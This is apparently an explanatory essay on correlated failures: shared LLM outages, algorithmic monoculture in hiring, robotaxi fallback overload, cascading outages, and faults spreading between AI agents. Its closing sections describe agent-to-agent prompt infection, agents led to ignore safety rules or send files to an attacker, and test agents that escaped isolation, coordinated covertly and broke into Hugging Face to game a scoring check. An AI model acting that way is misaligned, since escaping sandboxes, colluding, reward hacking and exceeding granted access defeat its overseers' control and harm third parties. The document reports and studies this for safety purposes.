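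Nobody has established a shared cause for the simultaneous outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. OpenAI blamed a routing error, and xAI blamed an outage at its computer centre in Memphis, according to ChannelNews' *AI Outage*. Anthropic said it had found the cause of Claude's errors and deployed a fix. *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok simultaneously hit by major outages* reports that xAI's European developer interface kept working while the American one failed, which is consistent with a local fault.

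The failure of three services on the same day led to speculation about a link, but the timing is strong evidence of one only if such outages are rare. If each service independently had an outage on 1 day in 50, all three would fail on the same day about once in 340 years, compared with about once every three years if each had one on 1 day in 10.

Each outage was a shared cause of failure for the products built on that company's models. Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), a service notice from Duke University's IT office, warned staff and students that the OpenAI outage could also disrupt other applications that rely on OpenAI's models.

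### The same person rejected everywhere

Applications can also fail together by making the same wrong decision about the same person. This can happen when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. Researchers call such reliance algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which one disease can destroy.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even when nothing unexpected happens. Concerns about monoculture usually focus on algorithms that work well until there is an unexpected event. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own imperfect judgement or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked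 candidate still available.

If both firms use the algorithm, the second to choose gets the candidate the algorithm ranked second. If it makes its own ranking instead, it gets its own first choice unless the other firm has already hired that person. The second firm does better with its own ranking when the algorithm is no better than human judgement, but should do better with the shared ranking when the algorithm is far better. At some accuracy in between, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well either way.

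At that point, a firm using its own judgement does better if its rival does the same, because the rival then takes the best candidates less often. Both firms would therefore hire better people, on average, without the algorithm. Yet if the algorithm becomes slightly more accurate, each firm will choose to use it whatever the other does. The paradox disappears when the algorithm is good enough, since a perfect ranking would get the two firms the two best candidates.

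Kleinberg and Raghavan are mainly concerned with the quality of the people hired. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, study the people whom every system fails, a problem they call outcome homogenization. They measure it as

homogenization = share of people whom every system fails ÷ product of the systems' failure rates

For instance, if two lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants and their mistakes are independent, we would expect 1% of applicants to be wrongly refused by both. If both wrongly refuse the same 5%, the measure is 5, because the overlap is five times what we would expect. A value of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce.

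Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing causes homogenization by training models on data such as American census records and German credit records. They either trained all the models on the same examples or gave each model its own sample from the same source. Models that shared examples were generally more likely to fail the same people than models with separate samples, although average accuracy was nearly identical in the two setups.

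Image classifiers built on CLIP, a large general-purpose model from OpenAI, showed less homogenization than classifiers trained from scratch, the opposite of what Bommasani and colleagues expected. Among the CLIP-based classifiers, homogenization was greater when developers left the shared model unchanged and trained only a small addition. Two products built on the same model may therefore fail differently if their makers have altered it enough.

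*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence from real hiring. It analysed 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by the company pymetrics using online games. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If the decisions had been independent, the figure would have been roughly 3%, since the software turned down 41.8% of applications on average. Among those who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, which is also more than chance would predict.

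The same model screened some of these people twice, because 42 models were used by more than one company. More often, different models assessed the same game results, which pymetrics kept for 330 days. In an earlier study, researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants rejected everywhere they applied was about what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. However, most of those companies probably didn't share a vendor, and the jobs were all entry-level.

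These figures count all rejections, including correct ones. Someone unsuited to ten jobs should get ten rejections, and the data cannot show how well the rejected applicants would have done the work. But when pymetrics ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of its models, each applicant was recommended by at least 52. By the software's own standards, then, people rejected everywhere they applied were suited to jobs with other employers.

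### Different models, similar mistakes

Companies that choose different suppliers may still get similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% of the time on the second. Random guessing among the wrong answers would have produced matches 13% and 33% of the time.

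Kim and colleagues found that models made more similar errors when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Part of the overlap may come from the questions, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and the researchers acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

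They also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate hiring. In the simulation, 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms' preferences had been random.

Human decision-makers share biases too, though apparently less so. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares 568 forecasts and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, while correlations between human forecasters typically fall between 0.1 and 0.3.

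Newer models still fail on the same problems. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 8 such problems, so checking the models two at a time would have underestimated the number of problems they all failed by about half. Seventeen is a small number, though, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

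Correlated errors make a second opinion less valuable. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine models used as judges were all wrong on 5.1% of items, about 51 in 1,000, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. A standard formula converts the average correlation between judges, *r*, into the number of independent judges that would be equally useful:

effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

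Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

Buying the second opinion from another supplier helps, but not much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs of 15 open models, using readings of the models' internal activity to judge whether they accepted false claims. By one method, choosing models from different families cut the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and by another method it rose slightly. If two models have the same error rate *p*, then

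shared errors = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while halving both error rates and keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2%.

Company names are also an unreliable guide to how differently models behave. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured the differences directly by comparing how well a program compressed two models' responses together and separately. Groups of five models that they chose for diversity on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

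Models may also agree more because they are getting better. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested ten open models on pairs of invented job applicants, before and after the training that turns a basic model into an assistant. This training made the models better at matching people's skills to jobs, but it also raised the share of applicants rejected by every model from 5.6% to 17.3%. Some of that increase is presumably agreement about which candidate is weaker. But the training also made models 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants, a bias that appeared or grew in eight of the ten.

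### The case for sharing

When applications share a component, its maker can fix it for all of them. PyPI stopped new downloads of the malicious LiteLLM by blocking one package. If ten separate packages had had the same weakness, each would have needed its own repair. Customers of a hosted model don't have to install the fix themselves. Sharing a model can also speed up detection if the supplier collects complaints from all the companies that use it.

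Sharing a model can also help applicants. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, applicants who found a job got one they liked better, on average, when every firm used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. The number of applications people could send also mattered less. With random preferences, someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, but only about twice as likely when all firms shared a model. Employers did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model and best when they used the latest models from different companies, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models.

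A shared algorithm can also combine several different ones. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) compares firms sharing a combined algorithm with firms using different algorithms. Firms sharing the combined algorithm hired the best candidates, followed closely by firms using different algorithms and less closely by firms sharing an ordinary one. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how much a hiring market can lose when firms follow shared advice, and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. But because overall welfare is a total, it may barely change if one qualified applicant is rejected everywhere and another equally good one gets the job.

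Using a diverse set of models can be less accurate than using the best one alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority vote did not always select the correct answer. Chen likewise found that combining models rarely beat using the best one. Each extra model also adds to a company's bill.

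Suppose the ten companies in the earlier example could avoid their shared component only by using worse suppliers, so that each application failed on 1.5% of days instead of 1%. Over 10,000 days, there would be 1,500 separate failures. With the shared component, there would be 900, plus ten days on which all ten applications fail. Switching suppliers would reduce total harm only if those ten days each did, on average, more harm than 60 separate failures. That is almost certainly not the case for applications that write marketing copy, but it might be for hospital systems, or for robotaxis that all stop in the same streets.

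## Overloaded fallbacks and harm to people who never used the product

Robotaxis (self-driving taxis) sometimes reach a situation they can't handle and request help from a human operator. When many of them run into trouble on the same streets, the requests arrive at once and the company's staff fall behind. Cars that need only a few seconds of advice then stay stopped in the road for many minutes. The people stuck behind them, or waiting for an ambulance stuck behind them, may never have used a robotaxi.

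### How a fallback falls behind

Suppose a company's helpers can clear 40 requests a minute and its cars send 20 a minute on average. If the cars get into trouble independently of one another, more than 40 requests arrive in only about one minute a month, and the helpers clear the excess in the next minute, so the company seems to have plenty of staff.

Then something confuses many cars at once, and demand jumps to 60 requests a minute. The queue now grows by 20 requests a minute. After 30 minutes, 600 are waiting, and a new request waits 15 minutes because the helpers, still working as fast as before, need that long to clear the ones ahead of it.

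If demand drops back to 20, the helpers need another 30 minutes to clear the queue. The half-hour surge has then caused an hour of delays, affecting 2,400 requests that waited seven and a half minutes on average. Over the whole day the helpers would still have been idle almost half the time, so the company would see no sign in its daily averages that it was understaffed.

This assumes that waiting cars don't cause further requests, but a stopped car can block the cars behind it, which then need help too. If every 20 waiting cars lead to one extra request a minute, the queue passes 400 after about 14 minutes. At that size it produces 20 extra requests a minute, which uses up all the helpers' spare capacity. The queue clears if the surge ends before then, but otherwise it keeps growing even after the surge is over.

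### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm, according to its filing to the state commission that regulates robotaxi services (Waymo, 2026).

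Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. The assistants advise the cars but don't steer them. About 70 are on duty at any time, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) puts the national fleet at about 3,000 cars, or more than 40 for each assistant on duty. These figures date from early 2026, so staffing on the day of the blackout may have been different.

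Some traffic lights went dark as early as noon, but Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the cars began sending far more requests for confirmation than usual, and the answers slowed down. Some cars stayed at dark intersections until someone replied. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

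Between noon and 11 pm, Waymo's cars in the area had 1,593 "stoppages", which the commission defines as stops of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Some accounts mistake this for the number of cars that stopped. KQED wrote of more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 had stalled. That is impossible if only 829 cars were in the area. The average was just under two stoppages per car, and the number of cars that stalled at least once is not public.

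The city's account is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's emergency, fire and police departments. Between about 3 and 8 pm, emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls took 2 hours 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

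Robotaxis obstructed the fire department at least three times. The first crew to reach the burning substation had to move a Waymo car to make room for other units. A stalled robotaxi held up an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 pm, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Staff had called the hotline about that car at 5:28, and at 5:55 they were still asking when Waymo's crew would come. At another fire, a robotaxi blocked a street that a fire unit needed. A dispatcher was still on hold 21 minutes after the city had first told robotaxi companies to avoid the area.

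Waymo cars also blocked public transit vehicles in seven of the incidents reported to the city, delaying one by 41 minutes.

The overload passed from one fallback to the next. Cars waited for remote assistants, dispatchers waited for the hotline, and first responders moved some cars themselves. The blackout had already made first responders unusually busy. Dispatchers received 3,978 emergency calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785, and calls to the fire department were 58% above average. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency department, complained at a hearing in March 2026 that first responders were becoming "default roadside assistance".

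The city had seen a smaller version of the problem six months earlier. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

### How much of the disruption did Waymo cause?

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the blackout and the number of dead traffic lights. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and in over 96% of the stoppages the car resumed driving by itself. Waymo also told the commission that many things can cause a stoppage, including a congested merge or another stationary vehicle, so the total is a poor measure of its effect on traffic.

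The 96% figure shows that few cars needed a tow truck, but it doesn't show how long the others stood in the road. A car that drove on after 40 minutes counts the same as one that drove on after three. If every stoppage had lasted only the two-minute minimum, the total would still have been 53 hours. The city can't check the durations because Waymo treats them as confidential. Waymo knows of two cases in which first responders had to move a car, while the city found at least four.

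The city is cautious about blaming Waymo. It identified 42 reported incidents involving robotaxis between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but says it is hard to separate the effects of stranded cars from those of the blackout. The large majority of the extra emergency calls had nothing to do with robotaxis. The city also thinks the 42 reports are a serious undercount, because staff put their other work ahead of filing reports. It argues that preparing for larger fleets and worse emergencies matters more than working out exactly who caused what.

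Waymo is probably right about the gridlock as a whole, since losing so many traffic lights would have jammed the city even without robotaxis. That doesn't excuse the ambulance's delay, because a disabled Waymo car blocked it, according to the city's records. The filing doesn't include what happened to the patient. Both sides also had a stake in the commission's decision, as the city wanted it to require emergency plans and publish data on stoppages, while Waymo argued that the blackout raised no issues that needed new rules.

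### Fewer requests or more helpers

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests early on, out of caution, and is now adapting them to a larger fleet. In a fleet of a few dozen cars, staff can answer these requests with little delay. When hundreds of cars send requests about the same problem, each request makes the other cars wait longer, and the delays caused by this precaution become a hazard.

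Since the blackout, Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Its staff can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for help less often. The queue example shows roughly how much such changes could help.

| Change | Longest queue | Longest wait | Time until the queue clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 15 minutes | 60 minutes |
| A quarter more helpers | 300 | 6 minutes | 40 minutes |
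| A quarter fewer requests during the surge | 150 | 4 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Surge ends after 10 minutes instead of 30 | 200 | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |

Cutting requests by a quarter works slightly better than adding a quarter more helpers, and doesn't require the company to pay people to wait for the next blackout. Ending the surge in requests early clears the queue soonest. But a company can't end it just by refusing new passengers, because the cars already on the road still have to get past traffic lights that have lost power. In San Francisco, reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service.

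The order in which helpers answer requests may also matter. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noticed that some robotaxis in pictures of the blackout were blocking others. Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. A badly managed queue could then cause longer delays than the shortage of helpers would alone. Smith was partly speculating, and Waymo has not published enough about its queue for anyone to check.

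At the hearing in March, Waymo would not say how many staff it had added to handle surges. A state law gave robotaxi companies until July 2026 to set up a phone line that connects first responders to a human operator within 30 seconds. This should spare dispatchers another 53-minute call, but a stopped car may still block the road after the operator answers. Among Waymo's remote staff, only a separate team for crashes and safety incidents can move stopped cars, and the fire department says remote operators sometimes fail to move them.

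More capacity would not prevent every case, because one car in the wrong place can harm a bystander even when there is no surge. The day before the hearing, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas.

### The Wuhan stoppage of March 2026

The trouble in San Francisco started with the power supply, but in Wuhan it seems to have started within the robotaxi service itself. On 31 March 2026, cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped in the middle of the city's roads. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic police officer who said that at least 100 cars were affected.

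The car doors still opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours. Police said nobody was injured. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, describes several rear-end collisions involving drivers who couldn't avoid the stopped cars. As in San Francisco, some of the harm fell on other people using the road.

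Passengers who asked for help had very different experiences. One said that the system hung up each time they pressed the emergency button and that it took more than 20 calls to reach customer service, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) includes the account of another passenger, who waited ten minutes for staff that a message on the car's screen had promised within five, then pressed the button and reached someone within seconds. Such differences are to be expected from an overloaded phone line, where getting through depends heavily on timing.

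If a car can't receive instructions, someone has to drive out to it, which is much slower than sending advice over a network. In a hypothetical case where ten crews each need 15 minutes per car, freeing 100 cars would take them two and a half hours. On an ordinary evening with a single stalled car, one crew could free it in 15 minutes.

The authorities have published little about the cause. The day after the stoppage, police blamed a suspected "system failure", and on 2 April the city's transport bureau promised to publish the results of its investigation. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reported that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details by late July, and FintecDaily found that Baidu still hadn't by early September. On a call with investors in May, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, mentioned only "system and operational complexities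 that only emerge at larger scale", according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Baidu Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026).

The most specific explanation is unofficial and comes from 凤凰网. It reported that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a safety rule that made them stop where they were. The article gives no source, but the passenger who got through to customer service was also told of a network failure. If the explanation is correct, this was a common-cause failure in which one broken connection both stopped the cars and prevented remote staff from helping them.

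China's response also affected companies whose cars had kept running. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported in April that regulators had stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles. Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or expand to new cities. Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide said their existing services were operating normally, but their shares fell around 2%. Regulators also told local governments to review their robotaxi programmes.

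The national review ended in late June, and some cities gradually resumed issuing permits. Apollo Go, which had suspended its Wuhan service on 1 April, reopened it in early August in a few districts, mostly suburban areas with less traffic. Some users in one of these districts still couldn't get a car.

By contrast, the United States had no federal safety law for self-driving cars as of May, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). A national pause limits how many cars the next failure can affect, but it also punishes companies that did nothing wrong, and it doesn't repair the fallback. A draft Chinese standard completed in June would address the fallback more directly by requiring self-driving cars to respond sensibly on their own when communications are unstable or remote help fails. Fewer cars would then need rescuing, whatever caused the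 Wuhan stoppage.

### Cascading overload in November 2026

Overload can also make parts of a system fail completely, leaving the remaining parts with more work. Engineers call this a cascading failure. Suppose ten servers share work equally and each runs at 80% of capacity. If one fails, the other nine take over its work and run at 89%. After a second failure, the remaining eight run at 100%. After a third, the remaining seven would have to run at 114%, so they begin to fail as well.

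On 12 November 2026, a failure of this kind cut off people around the world from their Outlook email. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden Windows defect that made some of its network servers unresponsive under heavy load. Planned maintenance had reduced the number of servers in use, traffic from the meeting program Teams had moved onto them, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft says the service would normally have handled these three conditions together. When servers stopped responding, the service automatically redistributed traffic. *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) reports that a containment system also failed.

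Moving traffic to other servers is a good fallback when the problem is limited to one server, but not when the others have the same defect and extra traffic triggers it. The disruption also spread to services that depended on the email system, including Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot.

The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, held departing planes on the ground nationwide for about five hours (CBS News, *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026). The FAA blamed a flood of data from two sites (Halldale, *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop*, 2026). A contractor had been updating old equipment at a remote location (Berger and Rose, *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*, 2026).

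The resulting instability disrupted communications at 17 air traffic centres. Three days later, officials were still considering user error, an installation problem and a faulty router as possible causes, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). The ground stop delayed more than 10,000 flights. The FAA also counted about 12,462 cancellations on the day of the stop, though the stop did not cause all of them.

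The ground stop was costly, but it protected the fallback. Planes waiting at their gates need very little from controllers, so the staff could concentrate on those already in the air. Waymo's suspension in San Francisco served a similar purpose, but it came almost an hour after the surge in requests began.

On Monday 16 November, JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble using the bank's services, and United Airlines briefly delayed departures. Many people online blamed AI agents for the run of failures. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI systems that can write and change code could be contributing.

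*Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) found no evidence that AI-assisted hacking was behind the outages. Chase blamed an internal software bug, and United cited a technology problem. *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Konkel, 2026) reported that officials saw no sign that the FAA's failure was a cyberattack or was connected to Microsoft's. Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb told Walker that the outages had nothing to do with AI-written code and were cascading failures of a kind that has existed for decades.

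It isn't clear that outages had become more common. The website Downdetector received nearly 6 million American problem reports in the week to 16 November, its highest weekly total in a year, but it counted three major outages over the previous 30 days, fewer than the typical five. The week was bad partly because several failures happened close together and affected widely used services.

Fong-Jones's explanation doesn't completely rule out a role for AI, because calling a failure a cascade explains how it spread but gives little information about who wrote the faulty code. Walker describes two indirect ways AI might have contributed. AI models can find security weaknesses so quickly that organisations are hurrying to update their software, and hurried updates cause more outages. AI also helps engineers write code faster, which leaves reviewers with more to check.

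If reviewers can't keep up, they are like Waymo's remote assistants in having more work than their staffing can handle. They may let the queue grow or check each change less carefully, and less careful checking is harder to notice than a line of stopped cars. So far this is only a plausible explanation for the November outages, because their published causes don't establish that AI wrote any of the faulty code or that an overworked reviewer approved it.

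## Faults that pass from one AI agent or text to the next

AI agents can pass faults to one another. If one agent writes a bad instruction into a shared file, another may read it, follow it and copy it somewhere else. False statements can spread through published text in much the same way, though usually more slowly. A stalled robotaxi, by contrast, may block the car behind it, but the second car's software still works.

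### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists measure how well a disease spreads by its reproduction number, R, the average number of people that one infected person infects. For AI, R is the average number of further systems or texts that one faulty one passes its fault to:

R = contacts × chance of passing the fault on at each contact

If a faulty agent sends messages to eight others, and each has a 10% chance of picking up the fault, R is 0.8. Those 0.8 new cases lead to 0.64 more on average, then 0.51, and so on. Including the first case, the total is

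1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

which is 5 when R is 0.8. If R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. In practice, such an outbreak can keep going until it runs out of systems to reach or someone stops it.

| R | Average number of cases in all | Average new cases in the tenth generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.6 |
| 1.1 | No limit | 2.6 |
| 2 | No limit | 1,024 |

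Small changes matter most when R is close to 1. Lowering it from 0.95 to 0.8 prevents three-quarters of the cases. If R is 2, a company has to prevent more than half of the transmissions to bring R below 1, by reducing contacts or making each one less risky.

Individual outbreaks can differ a lot from the average. If the number of new cases that each case causes varies at random (following a Poisson distribution), 45% of outbreaks with an R of 0.8 end with the first case, and the rest average about eight cases. Even when R is 2, about a fifth of outbreaks die out by chance. So a company that has seen two or three faults disappear on their own can't conclude that the next one will too.

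R also doesn't measure speed. If agents pass a fault on once a day, an outbreak with an R of 2 takes ten days to reach its tenth generation. If they pass it on every ten minutes, it takes an hour and 40 minutes, which is probably too fast for a company that relies on people to notice the problem and meet to discuss it.

### Where the comparison with disease fails

Unlike a sick person, who infects people nearby a few at a time, an agent can post one message where thousands of other agents will read it. The number of agents it reaches may therefore have little to do with how many it works with.

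People who recover from a disease often have some immunity, but agents may have none, as *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) points out. Clearing an agent's memory can remove a bad instruction, but the agent may pick it up again from the next file it reads. A company can protect every copy of a model at once by changing the system prompt. However, the copies are nearly identical, so if one is easy to infect, the others probably are too.

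For counting cases, the most important difference is that agents can develop the same fault without any contact. Two copies of one model, stuck on the same task, may well try the same forbidden shortcut. This is a common-cause failure, and counting it as contagion would overstate R. It also needs a different remedy, because keeping the agents apart would not prevent it.

### Experiments on agents

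Researchers showed in 2024 that instructions could spread between agents. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes two of the early studies. In *Prompt Infection*, by Lee and Tiwari, an agent that received a malicious instruction copied it to connected agents. In *Agent Smith*, by Gu and colleagues, simulated agents passed on a doctored image that made them ignore their safety rules. A 2025 study, *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, followed malicious instructions over several steps. Wu and colleagues report that it found defences against the spread could also make the agents worse at working together.

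In some of these early set-ups, the software stored and copied incoming material automatically, so no agent had to be persuaded. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would pass on ideas through ordinary conversation. They used a model to improve the wording of a belief over many rounds, then gave it to one of six agents on a shared coding project to spread. The beliefs ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over humans.

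The whale belief spread well. In one run, agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote code for translating whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, but couldn't because they had no email. Harmful beliefs generally spread less. Belief in AI supremacy spread among agents using Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Both kinds of belief spread less when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to pass the belief to the rest.

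A second experiment tested longer chains. Agents met in pairs, and between meetings they kept their files but lost their memory of the conversation. The messages now contained requests for actions, ranging from saving a cryptocurrency advertisement to deleting a user's files. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested four messages at length, and all four spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

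The message spread more often when agents saved it in the file holding their own standing instructions. These agents infected the next agent in 55% of meetings, compared with 17% for agents that saved it elsewhere and often overlooked it later. For R, the average number of agents each infected agent infects, to reach 1, the first group needs about two meetings per agent and the second about six. Preventing agents from editing these files might stop some outbreaks, but agents also use them to learn from experience.

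The most effective defence was a short warning about self-spreading ideas. No warned agent caught the message, even after the researchers tried to evolve new versions to get past the warning, and some warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete it. Giving agents a task also helped, mostly because infected agents got distracted and didn't pass the message on. Agents were also more suspicious when they believed they were on a social network.

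More capable models were not always harder to infect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the messages even when the researchers wrote them into its standing instructions, but GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In a simulated social network, the researchers' usual method failed to produce a message that spread. On Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, they found several attempts to spread such messages but no evidence that any had been very successful.

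Messages often changed as they spread. One that began by promoting American dominance turned into a note about the agents' computer infrastructure, and it kept spreading. The loss of its original meaning makes it less worrying as a source of harm but harder to detect, because a monitor that searches for the original wording would miss the later versions.

A warning about strange ideas may not help when the bad instruction looks like normal work. Wu and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent tested this by giving agents the record of a job in which earlier steps had broken the rules and telling them to continue. The agents did something harmful in at most one of 20 scenarios (0–5%) on normal tasks, but in 40–95% after inheriting the bad work. Direct requests for the same harmful acts succeeded 5 to 45 percentage points less often than the inherited work did.

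These results suggest that an agent that is very unlikely to start a fault can still be very likely to continue one. In a large group, even a rare fault is likely to start somewhere. If each of 20,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of inventing a forbidden shortcut, there is an 86% chance that at least one will. How far the shortcut then spreads depends on the other agents. But Wu and colleagues did not observe a whole outbreak. They used a modified model to generate the bad records and inserted them directly as the agent's earlier work. An agent might be more suspicious of a message from a stranger than of its own work.

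*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports outbreaks in groups of 30 agents, three of which were infected at the start. The number of infected agents grew roughly steadily, by about one every two time steps, rather than doubling repeatedly as in the table, because agents met each other at a limited rate. When infected assistants wrote something for others to read, they included the false belief 69% of the time, but GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6 did so about half as often. Between 96% and 100% of infected assistants also sent files to the attacker, so the infection was harmful whether or not it spread further.

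Once a fault has spread, repairing its source is not enough. *INFA-Guard* (2026) describes a case where a defence finds and repairs the agents that started an attack, but the system still fails because the agents they influenced keep spreading the attack.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security weaknesses. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from each other and from the internet. Some found ways to exchange messages and get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

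*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who work for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, went to OpenAI's offices to study the incident. They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% were copies of an unreleased research model, and most of the rest were the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

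Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, so they looked for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the effort was pointless because the agents were trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

| Date | Event |
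|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first known message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity causes an internal outage, and OpenAI opens a security investigation |
| 8 July | Tests are running again, and agents set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents join the attack on Hugging Face |
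| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has detected and contained an intrusion |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert leads staff to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion |

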